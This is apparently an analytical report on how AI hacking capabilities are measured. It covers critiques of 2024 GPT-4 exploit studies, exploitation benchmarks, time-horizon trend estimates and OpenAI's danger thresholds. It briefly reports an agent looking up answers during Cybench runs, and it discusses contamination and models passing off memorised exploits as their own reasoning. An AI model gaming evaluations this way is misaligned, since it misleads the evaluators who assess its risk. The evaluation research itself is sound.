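| Only a target | Find a flaw, understand it and exploit it | The mock websites of February 2024; the agent teams of Zhu and colleagues; CVE-Bench without descriptions |
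| The type of flaw | Find where the flaw is and exploit it | AgentCyberRange's web tasks at the highest level, which also point to the right page |
| The catalogue description | Work out the exact fault from a few sentences and exploit it | CVE-Bench with descriptions; CyberGym's standard level, which adds source code and asks only for a crash |
| The full advisory | Anything from the same work to copying a sample exploit | The Windows test by Xiao and colleagues, which adds the fix |
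| The fix | Work backwards from the repair to the flaw, then exploit it | The first stage of the Firefox test; CyberGym's highest level |
| An input that triggers the flaw | Turn a crash into control of the program | ExploitGym; the second stage of the Firefox test |
| A public exploit | Adapt it to the target and run it | Possibly the April 2024 study, through web search |

Attackers can sometimes study a fix before most users can install it. Mozilla, for example, puts Firefox fixes into its public source code before it ships them to users. The median gap was 19 days for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied.

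Catalogue descriptions vary so much that two agents given them may have had very different amounts of help. One CVE-Bench task involves a missing permission check in a WordPress add-on for online courses. Its description gives the affected versions and the possible damage, but places the fault only in "multiple functions". Zhu and colleagues used the published fix to find the right page when they wrote their own exploit for the task. For other flaws, the advisory contains sample code.

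Some kinds of help don't fit on this scale. Fan and colleagues distinguish black-box tests, in which the agent can only interact with a running service, from white-box tests, in which it can read the source code. CVE-Bench is black-box and CyberGym is white-box. Agents without a description may also get other useful facts. For one of its goals, CVE-Bench supplies an ordinary user's name and password. In the agent-team study, Zhu and colleagues adapted the prompts to each flaw and supplied necessary information such as a user account. The hacking guides in their bibliography cover general types of flaw, although they write that they collected documents for "the specific vulnerability at hand", which, taken literally, would have given away the answer.

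### The missing baselines

The dispute began with the group's earlier paper, on mock websites. In February 2024 the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the paper did not compare GPT-4 with existing hacking tools. Standard programs such as sqlmap and Burp had long been able to find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. Without that comparison, readers could not tell from GPT-4's 11 successes in 15 tasks whether it gave attackers anything new.

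Rohlf thought GPT-4 needed about as many attempts as a traditional tool would, or slightly fewer. That comparison is rough because he had to guess that the paper's "function calls" were web requests, and an agent's function call can be any use of a tool. He also objected that the researchers had released neither their prompts nor details of the websites, so nobody else could judge how hard the tasks were.

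The group answered part of the objection in its later studies. ZAP and Metasploit, the two scanners that scored zero in the April study, scored zero again on the 14 flaws in the agent-team study. But neither study tested sqlmap or Burp alone. In the agent-team study, Zhu and colleagues gave sqlmap to the specialist in database injection and ZAP to another specialist, so some of the team's success may have come from the tools.

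### Eleven public exploits

Chris Rohlf's second critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), concerned the study of real software. He pointed out that the agent could search the web. He had looked for public exploits and found them for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The National Vulnerability Database, the official US catalogue, linked to each exploit, and the database entry was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long.

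Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had combined "existing content and code snippets" and had not shown that it could analyse a flaw and write an exploit for it. He accepted the result as a legitimate demonstration of automation but rejected the broader claim that the agent could exploit flaws autonomously.

Rohlf also tried one case himself. GPT-4 failed when given only the catalogue description, because the description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits contained. (The passage names a flaw in a Python package, but the missing detail fits a different flaw in the set, one in software for running programs in isolation.) He doesn't report how many times he tried or whether GPT-4 had a copy of the target to experiment on. An agent with a command line might have found the detail by trial and error. This is thin evidence, but it tests the condition that the study left out, in which the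 model has the description but no web search.

Other security specialists were doubtful. The Stack showed the paper to Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security firm Eclypsium, who said it "shows no real evidence" and complained that it contained no test results or explanation of how the exploitation worked. In September 2024 Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that the 87% figure might be overstated.

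Much of the coverage left out the search tool. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) said the agent had "only their security advisories to go on". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeated the 87% figure without mentioning web search. The survey also describes the flaws in the agent-team study as unpublished and previously unknown, although all 14 were in the public catalogue.

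### Opportunity and use

Rohlf showed that the agent could have found exploits online, but without a record of its searches he could not show that it had used them. He also found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws. GPT-4 failed on only two of the 15, so it must have succeeded on at least two of those four.

One of them was the database-timing flaw, which came from an academic paper and has no catalogue entry that could link to an exploit. Fang and colleagues report that the agent wrote and ran its own program to exploit the flaw. A 2017 paper had already described the general attack, so GPT-4 may have learned the method in training or looked it up, but it still had to apply it to a particular online shop.

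Another of the agent's successful runs took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating a website. Somebody with a finished exploit would also have to navigate the site, so the length of a run doesn't show whether the agent wrote the exploit itself.

GPT-4's lead over the nine other models is just as ambiguous. Fang and colleagues suggested that it might be an "emergent capability", an ability that appears in stronger models when weaker ones show no sign of it, but said this needed more investigation. They also noted that the other models seemed much worse at using tools. A model that can't use its tools will fail whether it is writing an exploit or running someone else's.

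The agent succeeded 13 times with vulnerability descriptions and once without them. Even a gap this large could arise whether the agent wrote the exploits itself or looked them up. A description explains the flaw, which would help an agent write an exploit, and names the product and version, which would help it search for an existing one.

GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws without the descriptions but exploited only one of them. This is weak evidence that it could not write exploits for flaws it had identified, because a flaw counted as identified if the agent found it in any of five runs. If it identified each flaw in only one run and then had its usual 40% chance of success, it would have exploited one or none of the five about a third of the time.

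### What a training cutoff rules out

A training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. For the GPT-4 version in the study, the stated cutoff was 6 November 2023. Eleven of the 15 flaws entered the catalogue after that date, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, or 82%. Fang and colleagues particularly emphasize the flaw in a Python package, for which GPT-4 wrote working code even though the flaw was not in its training data.

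The training cutoff is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects that GPT-4 had memorised the exploits, but it doesn't answer the objection about web search, because a search tool gives the model access to whatever is online on the day of the test. Every flaw newer than the cutoff had a public description by then, since the researchers gave that description to the agent. The agent may even be more likely to search for a recent flaw, because the model has no memory of it.

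The cutoff also does not fully rule out memorisation, because the study dates each flaw by its catalogue entry, and a fix or discussion can become public earlier. Two of the 11 newer flaws have catalogue numbers from 2023 but entries from February and March 2024. The numbers were probably reserved months before the entries appeared, so information about the flaws may have been online before the cutoff.

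Fang and colleagues write that, without descriptions, GPT-4 identified 33.3% of all 15 flaws and 55.6% of the 11 published after the cutoff. One of these numbers must be wrong, because no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. The closest is six, which gives 54.5%, but GPT-4 identified only five flaws in total. Five out of nine is 55.6%, and GPT-4 exploited nine of the newer flaws when it had descriptions, so the researchers may have divided by nine instead of 11. In that case, all five identified flaws were newer ones, and the correct rate is 45%. Readers cannot confirm this without the results for each flaw.

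### The authors' side

The researchers do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. The Stack messaged the lead author and got no answer. On 2 May 2024, eleven days after Rohlf's second critique, the university published *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), which discusses both papers and their press coverage but not the criticism.

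Before the second critique appeared, Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". That is consistent with Rohlf's description of the agent as automating work that people could already do.

The agent-team study comes closest to a reply, although it does not cite Rohlf. Zhu and colleagues write that they checked by hand that the agents did not look up the flaws, through search engines or otherwise. Without descriptions of the flaws, the agent team still exploited six of the 14. In one run, an agent exploited a different cross-site scripting flaw from the one in the catalogue entry, so it cannot simply have copied an exploit for that entry.

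These results are evidence that GPT-4 could attack some real websites without a published exploit for the flaw. They do not show that it could devise an unfamiliar kind of attack, because the flaws were of well-known types and the agents had hacking guides and specialised tools.

The same paper also reports a test close to the missing control. Zhu and colleagues gave a single GPT-4 agent the descriptions of the 14 flaws, and it exploited about 11 of them. If that agent could not search for exploits, this result would be a strong answer to Rohlf. But the researchers mention their check on searching only when describing the team's specialists, and do not say whether it also covered the single agent. They also told the single agent where on each website the flaw was, which a catalogue description may not reveal.

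The gap in the agent's performance with and without a description is therefore well supported, since it appears in two studies by the same group. The April 2024 study does not establish that GPT-4 wrote most of its exploits independently, because the researchers have published no evidence that rules out copying.

### Withheld prompts and missing transcripts

OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish their prompts. The researchers offered the prompts on request but did not release their code or the transcripts of the runs. Zhu and colleagues withheld both code and prompts for the agent-team study, also at OpenAI's request.

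Rohlf argued that publication would put nobody at risk, because criminals probably have similar tools already, and that defenders need the information. Someone who disagrees with him about publishing the prompts could still ask for a list of the agent's search queries and the pages it opened, which would probably have settled the dispute without giving anyone a hacking tool.

Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty with a separate evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, which had reported much weaker hacking performance and whose agent was not public. Fang and colleagues wrote that the difference in results was hard to understand without access to that agent, and guessed that it was largely due to the prompt. If a prompt matters that much, an outsider who rebuilds Fang and colleagues' agent with a new prompt and gets a lower score cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the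 new prompt is worse.

No independent rerun of the April 2024 study is known either. Outsiders know the 15 flaws, the tools and the public software framework behind the agent, so they could build something similar. But a new test with web search would differ from the original, because the web now contains more about these flaws and about the study itself. Newer models may also have seen the flaws in training.

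Testing the missing condition in 2024, with descriptions but no web search, would have cost about $264 for five runs on each of the 15 flaws, the same as the original runs. If GPT-4 had then exploited seven or fewer of the 13 flaws it had exploited before, and neither of the other two, chance would have been an unlikely explanation for the drop.

The group was more open with CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues published its code and data, which let other researchers look for grading faults, test newer models and try different scaffolds. Those checks led to fixes that changed scores. Nobody outside the group can check the grading of the 2024 runs in the same way.

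Even when given the descriptions, agents using GPT-4o had a far lower success rate on CVE-Bench's 40 flaws than the 87% reported in April 2024. The gap is much too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that web search produced the earlier result, because CVE-Bench uses different agents, an automatic grader and a different set of flaws, all in web applications.

### Keeping answers out of the test

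Publishing a benchmark lets others check it but makes contamination more likely for later models, even if every vulnerability was new when the evaluators chose it. Private tasks stay uncontaminated for longer, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults. An evaluator can instead publish half the tasks and keep the rest private. If the two halves are equally hard, a much higher score on the public half suggests contamination.

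Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up answers, but not from remembering them. It also changes what the evaluation measures, since real attackers can search the web. A company that is slow to install fixes has reason to worry about an agent that can find and run a public exploit, whoever wrote it. But to estimate how soon attacks could begin after a fix appears, when no exploit is public yet, evaluators need to know whether the agent can write one itself.

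Searching the transcripts can reveal when an agent looked up an answer, as it did in CAISI's review of its Cybench runs. Memorised answers are harder to detect, because a model that remembers an exploit may type the same commands as one that works it out. Milner and colleagues traced few flags to memory or outside lookup, but such a search can miss memorised answers that the model presents as its own reasoning.

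The most informative remedy is to run the same tasks at several levels of information, as CVE-Bench, CyberGym and AgentCyberRange do. If the score rises a lot when the agent receives a description of the flaw, that suggests the main obstacle was finding or understanding the flaw. If the score stays low even when the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, the difficulty lies in building the exploit. Evaluators have to run each level both with and without web access, because an agent with access may again use the description as a search query.

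A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also concerned what the models had to do. The security company AISLE had tested whether cheaper models could match some of Mythos Preview's findings. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* explains that AISLE in effect asked the models to describe how an exploit might work, not to build and test one. The results also did not show that a cheap open model could find the same flaws if pointed at a large body of code, though public discussion often treated them as if they did. Ignoring the easier task made the gap between Mythos Preview and cheaper models look too small, much as ignoring the search tool in 2024 had made GPT-4 look more capable than the evidence warranted.

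### Tests with no exploit to copy

Later tests give much better evidence that models can write exploits. In the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues gave the models neither internet access nor the advisories. They also removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had added to each fix, since such a test can contain an input that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model, still built exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. Two older and weaker Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, built one each.

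The companion test on Windows had further safeguards. All 21 flaws became public after the models' training cutoffs, and the models had no network access. A separate language model read the transcripts, reran the exploits and checked that each one used the assigned flaw. The models did have the fix and the advisory, so Mythos Preview's eight full exploits show that it could write an exploit once it knew what had changed, but not that it could have found the flaws on its own.

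In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, so the benchmark tests only the last stage of the work, turning that input into a working exploit. Wang and colleagues report 157 exploits for Mythos Preview. Copying is a less likely explanation for these than for the 2024 result, because the researchers have no working exploit for many of the tasks.

The most direct test of Rohlf's objection is Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan gave two agents a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed. Both agents learned to read and change the program's memory by studying the source code and experimenting, and they solved most of Heelan's challenges in less than an hour each. Heelan released the code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw output, so others can check how the agents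 did it. Because the experiment used only one flaw, it cannot show how often agents would succeed on others.

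## How scores become trends and forecasts

A success rate alone cannot show how fast AI systems are improving, because it depends on how hard the tasks are, and evaluators keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones. AISI and others put old and new models on one scale by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. The claim that hacking ability doubles every few months means that this time horizon doubles. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, devised the method for software tasks.

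### From scores to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method, which starts with people. They paid professionals to attempt most of their 170 tasks and gave each task a length equal to the geometric mean of the successful times. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt counts for less.) Agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

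p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success on tasks of that length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon, because the exponent is zero when t equals h, and p is then one half. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from them:

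h(q) = h × 2^(−L/β), where L = ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose an agent solves 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The logarithms of its odds of success (the log-odds) are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Task length doubles twice at each step, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, which is the value of β. The 50% horizon is one hour. For an 80% success rate, L is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is 60 / 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 12 minutes. This is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

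A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

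### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, evaluators take the models that were the most capable when they came out, plot each one's horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b × date

If the dates are in months, the doubling time D is 1/b. For example, if one agent has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and another reaches 48 minutes ten months later, the horizon has doubled twice in ten months, so D is five months. Extending the line predicts a horizon of h × 2^(m/D) after m more months.

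Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for software tasks between 2019 and early 2025. They resampled task groups, individual tasks and runs to get a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The exponential shape is an observation about past models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not assume the growth. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential. But METR acknowledges that growth that later levels off also looks exponential early on, so a good fit to the past cannot rule out a slowdown.

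### What AISI's estimates rest on

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines.

AISI calculates these horizons at 80% success. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's setup, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the single tasks in its suite.

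AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and those six have few human timings. The longest takes 12 hours. The trend is therefore least well supported at the longest task lengths, where the newest models fall.

AISI checked whether the trend depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the choice of models had little effect on the trend. But AISI gave every model the same tasks and measured them all against the same human times, so any error in the tasks or times would remain whichever model it left out.

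Part of the drop from eight months to 4.7 may also come from a difference in the periods covered. The February figure uses data starting in late 2024, and AISI's post gives no start date for the November figure. If the November figure included earlier years, when progress was slower, the two would differ even if nothing had changed between November and February.

### When models run out of hard tasks

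Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks in every run, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run under the same cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. Without them, the results set a lower limit on the horizon but almost no upper limit.

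Solving six tasks out of six still leaves a wide range of possible horizons. The exact 95% interval for the model's success rate on tasks of that kind is 54% to 100%. Suppose the tasks take ten hours each and β is 0.6, as in the example above. The 80% horizon is then about two and a half hours if the true rate is 54%, and about 400 hours if it is 99%. In practice, the model's results on shorter tasks help raise the lower figure, but AISI's suite has no tasks longer than these that could bring down the upper one.

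METR's time-horizon estimates for software tasks have had the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long humans took for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

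With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. The two calculations also used slightly different sets of models and different testing software, but METR attributes most of the change to the tasks. It thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Replacing a saturated test can therefore change the measured pace of progress by a fifth even if the models stay the same.

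Public hacking benchmarks have saturated even faster. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that the firm's agents passed every public benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has some interest in calling public tests useless, but the later perfect score on Cybench supports its claim of saturation.

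### Why slopes agree better than levels

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks, from one-line commands to competition puzzles. Peters found a doubling time of about five months, close to AISI's later figure. But the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software.

Lyptus repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It also reports a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at the smaller of the study's two token budgets.

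In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of time horizons on software tasks at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Commands and hacking puzzles | About 5 months since 2019 | 6 minutes at 50% |
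| AISI, November 2025 | Single hacking tasks | 8 months | |
| AISI, February 2026 | Single hacking tasks | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes at 80%, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours at 50% |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours at 50% |

The levels in the last column differ far more than the doubling times do. Connecting Peters's six minutes in June 2025 to Lyptus's three hours for a model released in February 2026 would imply a thirtyfold rise in eight months, or a doubling every 1.6 months. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so most of the jump probably comes from the difference in method.

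The largest difference is probably in the human times. Peters had measured times only for the Cybench tasks, and used them to estimate times for the other puzzles with help from a language model. The Cybench times come from the fastest team in a professional contest, which is much quicker than a typical expert, so they make both the tasks and the horizons look short. In the comments on the study, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the gap with METR. The agents also had only one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, which would have lowered their scores.

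Even competent people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to make the same repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. An agent's horizon could therefore change by a factor of ten depending on who was timed, even if its performance stayed the same. AISI's pages give both 14 hours and 20 hours for the human work in its cyber range The Last Ones. That gap is half a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress at AISI's February rate.

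Errors like these mostly don't change the slope. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the whole line moves down without tilting. Sampling unusually easy or hard tasks has a similar effect, since it raises or lowers all the models' horizons together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in their trend than in any particular model's horizon.

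*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in METR's human task times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

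Errors in task times can distort the slope of the trend if they vary with task length. Suppose AISI's best horizon rose from 15 minutes to four hours in 18.8 months, which is four doublings at 4.7 months each. If the "four-hour" tasks really take an expert two hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time is 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. AISI has few timings for its six longest tasks, so its trend could have the same kind of error.

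Even when the human time for a task is correct, it can be an uneven measure of the task's difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes and climbed steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would lie in the middle of it, and some of the recent doublings required little improvement in ability.

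The hacking studies also agree less than they first appear to. Peters found a doubling time of five months since 2019, but Lyptus found 9.8 months, almost twice as long, from the same starting point. Peters's line passes through only seven models, and the two oldest received zeros on the puzzles without attempting them. It is better to compare periods that begin in 2024, for which Lyptus found 5.7 months, while AISI found 4.7 and calculated 4.2 from METR's software results. These estimates still share METR's method and many of the same models, and Peters and Lyptus both used the InterCode puzzles and a set of command-line exercises.

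### How an error in the doubling time grows

An error in a model's starting horizon stays the same in proportion throughout the forecast. If today's horizon is twice as long as it should be, the forecast for two years from now will also be twice as long as it should be. An error in the doubling time, D, compounds the further ahead the forecast goes, because D is in the exponent of the formula. The table starts each estimate from a horizon of one hour.

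| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, software, November 2026) | 10 hours | 102 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 6 hours | 34 hours |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 4 hours | 18 hours |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | 2 hours | 5 hours |

AISI's two estimates, made three months apart, lead to forecasts of 34 hours and eight hours. Even the narrow range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI found by leaving out one model at a time leads to forecasts ranging from 58 hours down to 28 after two years.

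Forecasts of when a model will reach a given horizon are somewhat steadier. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour work week takes 5.3 doublings, which is 25 months if each doubling takes 4.7 months and 43 months if each takes eight. An error of 2.3 times in the starting level, the size ErnestScribbler considered, shifts the date by less than six months at the faster rate. Uncertainty about the starting level therefore matters less for planning than disagreement about the doubling time.

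Long extrapolations are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what a horizon of weeks would mean. Cotra observes that a one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide between several workers, while a month-long project usually breaks into parts that different people can do. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, if other agents divided up the work and kept good records. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because planning the division is itself a long task. Even so, we may learn much less about ability from a projected rise from 100 hours to 200 than from a rise from one hour to two.

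### Seven months ahead of trend

Researchers can measure progress without timing how long humans take on tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. Epoch AI used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of scores. It then compared Mythos Preview with the straight line that earlier models had followed since early 2025.

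Mythos Preview scored about as high as that trend line predicts for a model released seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits and much better at it than GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why others had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid part of the gap.

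Much of the seven-month lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency. The index also mixes scoring rules. Most scores are for single runs, but the smart-contract score is for success within eight attempts and OpenAI's range results are for success within 16. Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. This choice matters little, since the results barely changed for any maximum of 50% or more.

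Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it turned to the public record. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of new high-severity and critical CVEs was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. A much better model could have caused this rise, but Anthropic had also launched Project Glasswing at the same time, a programme that gave organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with Mythos Preview. The extra searching would find more flaws even if the model were no better than its predecessors.

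Results from curl, a program for transferring data, suggest a smaller gain. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went deeper than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program and had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

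Epoch AI says it is unclear how large the advance in finding flaws is. It suspects that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, which would save experts a lot of checking. The "seven months ahead" figure therefore applies to building exploits, not to hacking as a whole.

Evaluators can also measure in months how far one group of models trails another. AISI found that, on 70 of its single tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models released four months earlier. At AISI's February rate, four months is a little less than one doubling.

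### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for software have a longer record than those for hacking, and they have erred in both directions. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about eight hours by November 2026. At the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues reported for 2024, a doubling every 143 days, it would have reached about 19 hours, though they trusted that rate less because it rested on few models. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is above both figures, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

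Some expectations for AI progress in 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate, but there was no large jump.

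In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. By late November, METR's highest figure for public models was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the revision. This is not a clean test, because new tasks may give different horizons. Still, the Opus 4.6 estimate was so uncertain that it was weak grounds for such a large revision.

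Extrapolated horizons have been a worse guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real research tasks, which works out at about 12 minutes. Internal research differs from hacking, and messy projects differ from tests with a clear pass mark in ways that have little to do with length. But the gap is far larger than disagreement over human timings on METR's own tasks could explain.

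AISI has so far revised its estimates of the rate of progress in hacking only upwards. Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A rough projection from there puts the best horizon in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, at about 28 minutes using AISI's November rate and about 40 minutes using its February rate. Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more under the same token cap. AISI had described its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, and anyone who used it to forecast would have underestimated Mythos Preview with either rate.

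## When a result shows that a danger threshold has been crossed

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous now, which can't be read directly from a success rate or a trend line. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of dangerous capability. Less than four weeks later, in September, it announced that the model had reached that level. The first announcement meant only that OpenAI could not show the model fell short of Critical, while the second required evidence that the model could do specific things.

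### What High and Critical require

OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In cybersecurity, the High level is for models that could enable working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

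A model can reach Critical either by building zero-day exploits or by carrying out a new attack from start to finish. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, so a model must succeed on a range of targets to meet it. A few attacks could meet the second, but someone has to judge whether the targets were hardened, the strategy was new and the attack covered every stage.

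OpenAI uses numerical cut-offs in biology, which it calls indicative thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers. OpenAI relies on the higher figure because a model may refuse questions it could answer. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Numerical thresholds make a decision easier to check, but people still have to choose them. For several newer tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult and that it consulted 14 outside experts.

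### Why "it can" needs fewer tasks than "it cannot"

A single working exploit for a previously unknown flaw proves that a model can produce one, even if the model fails on many other targets. Evaluators therefore need few tasks to establish an ability, but they must check each success carefully, because a wrongly graded run or a target with missing defences could otherwise lead to a false rating.

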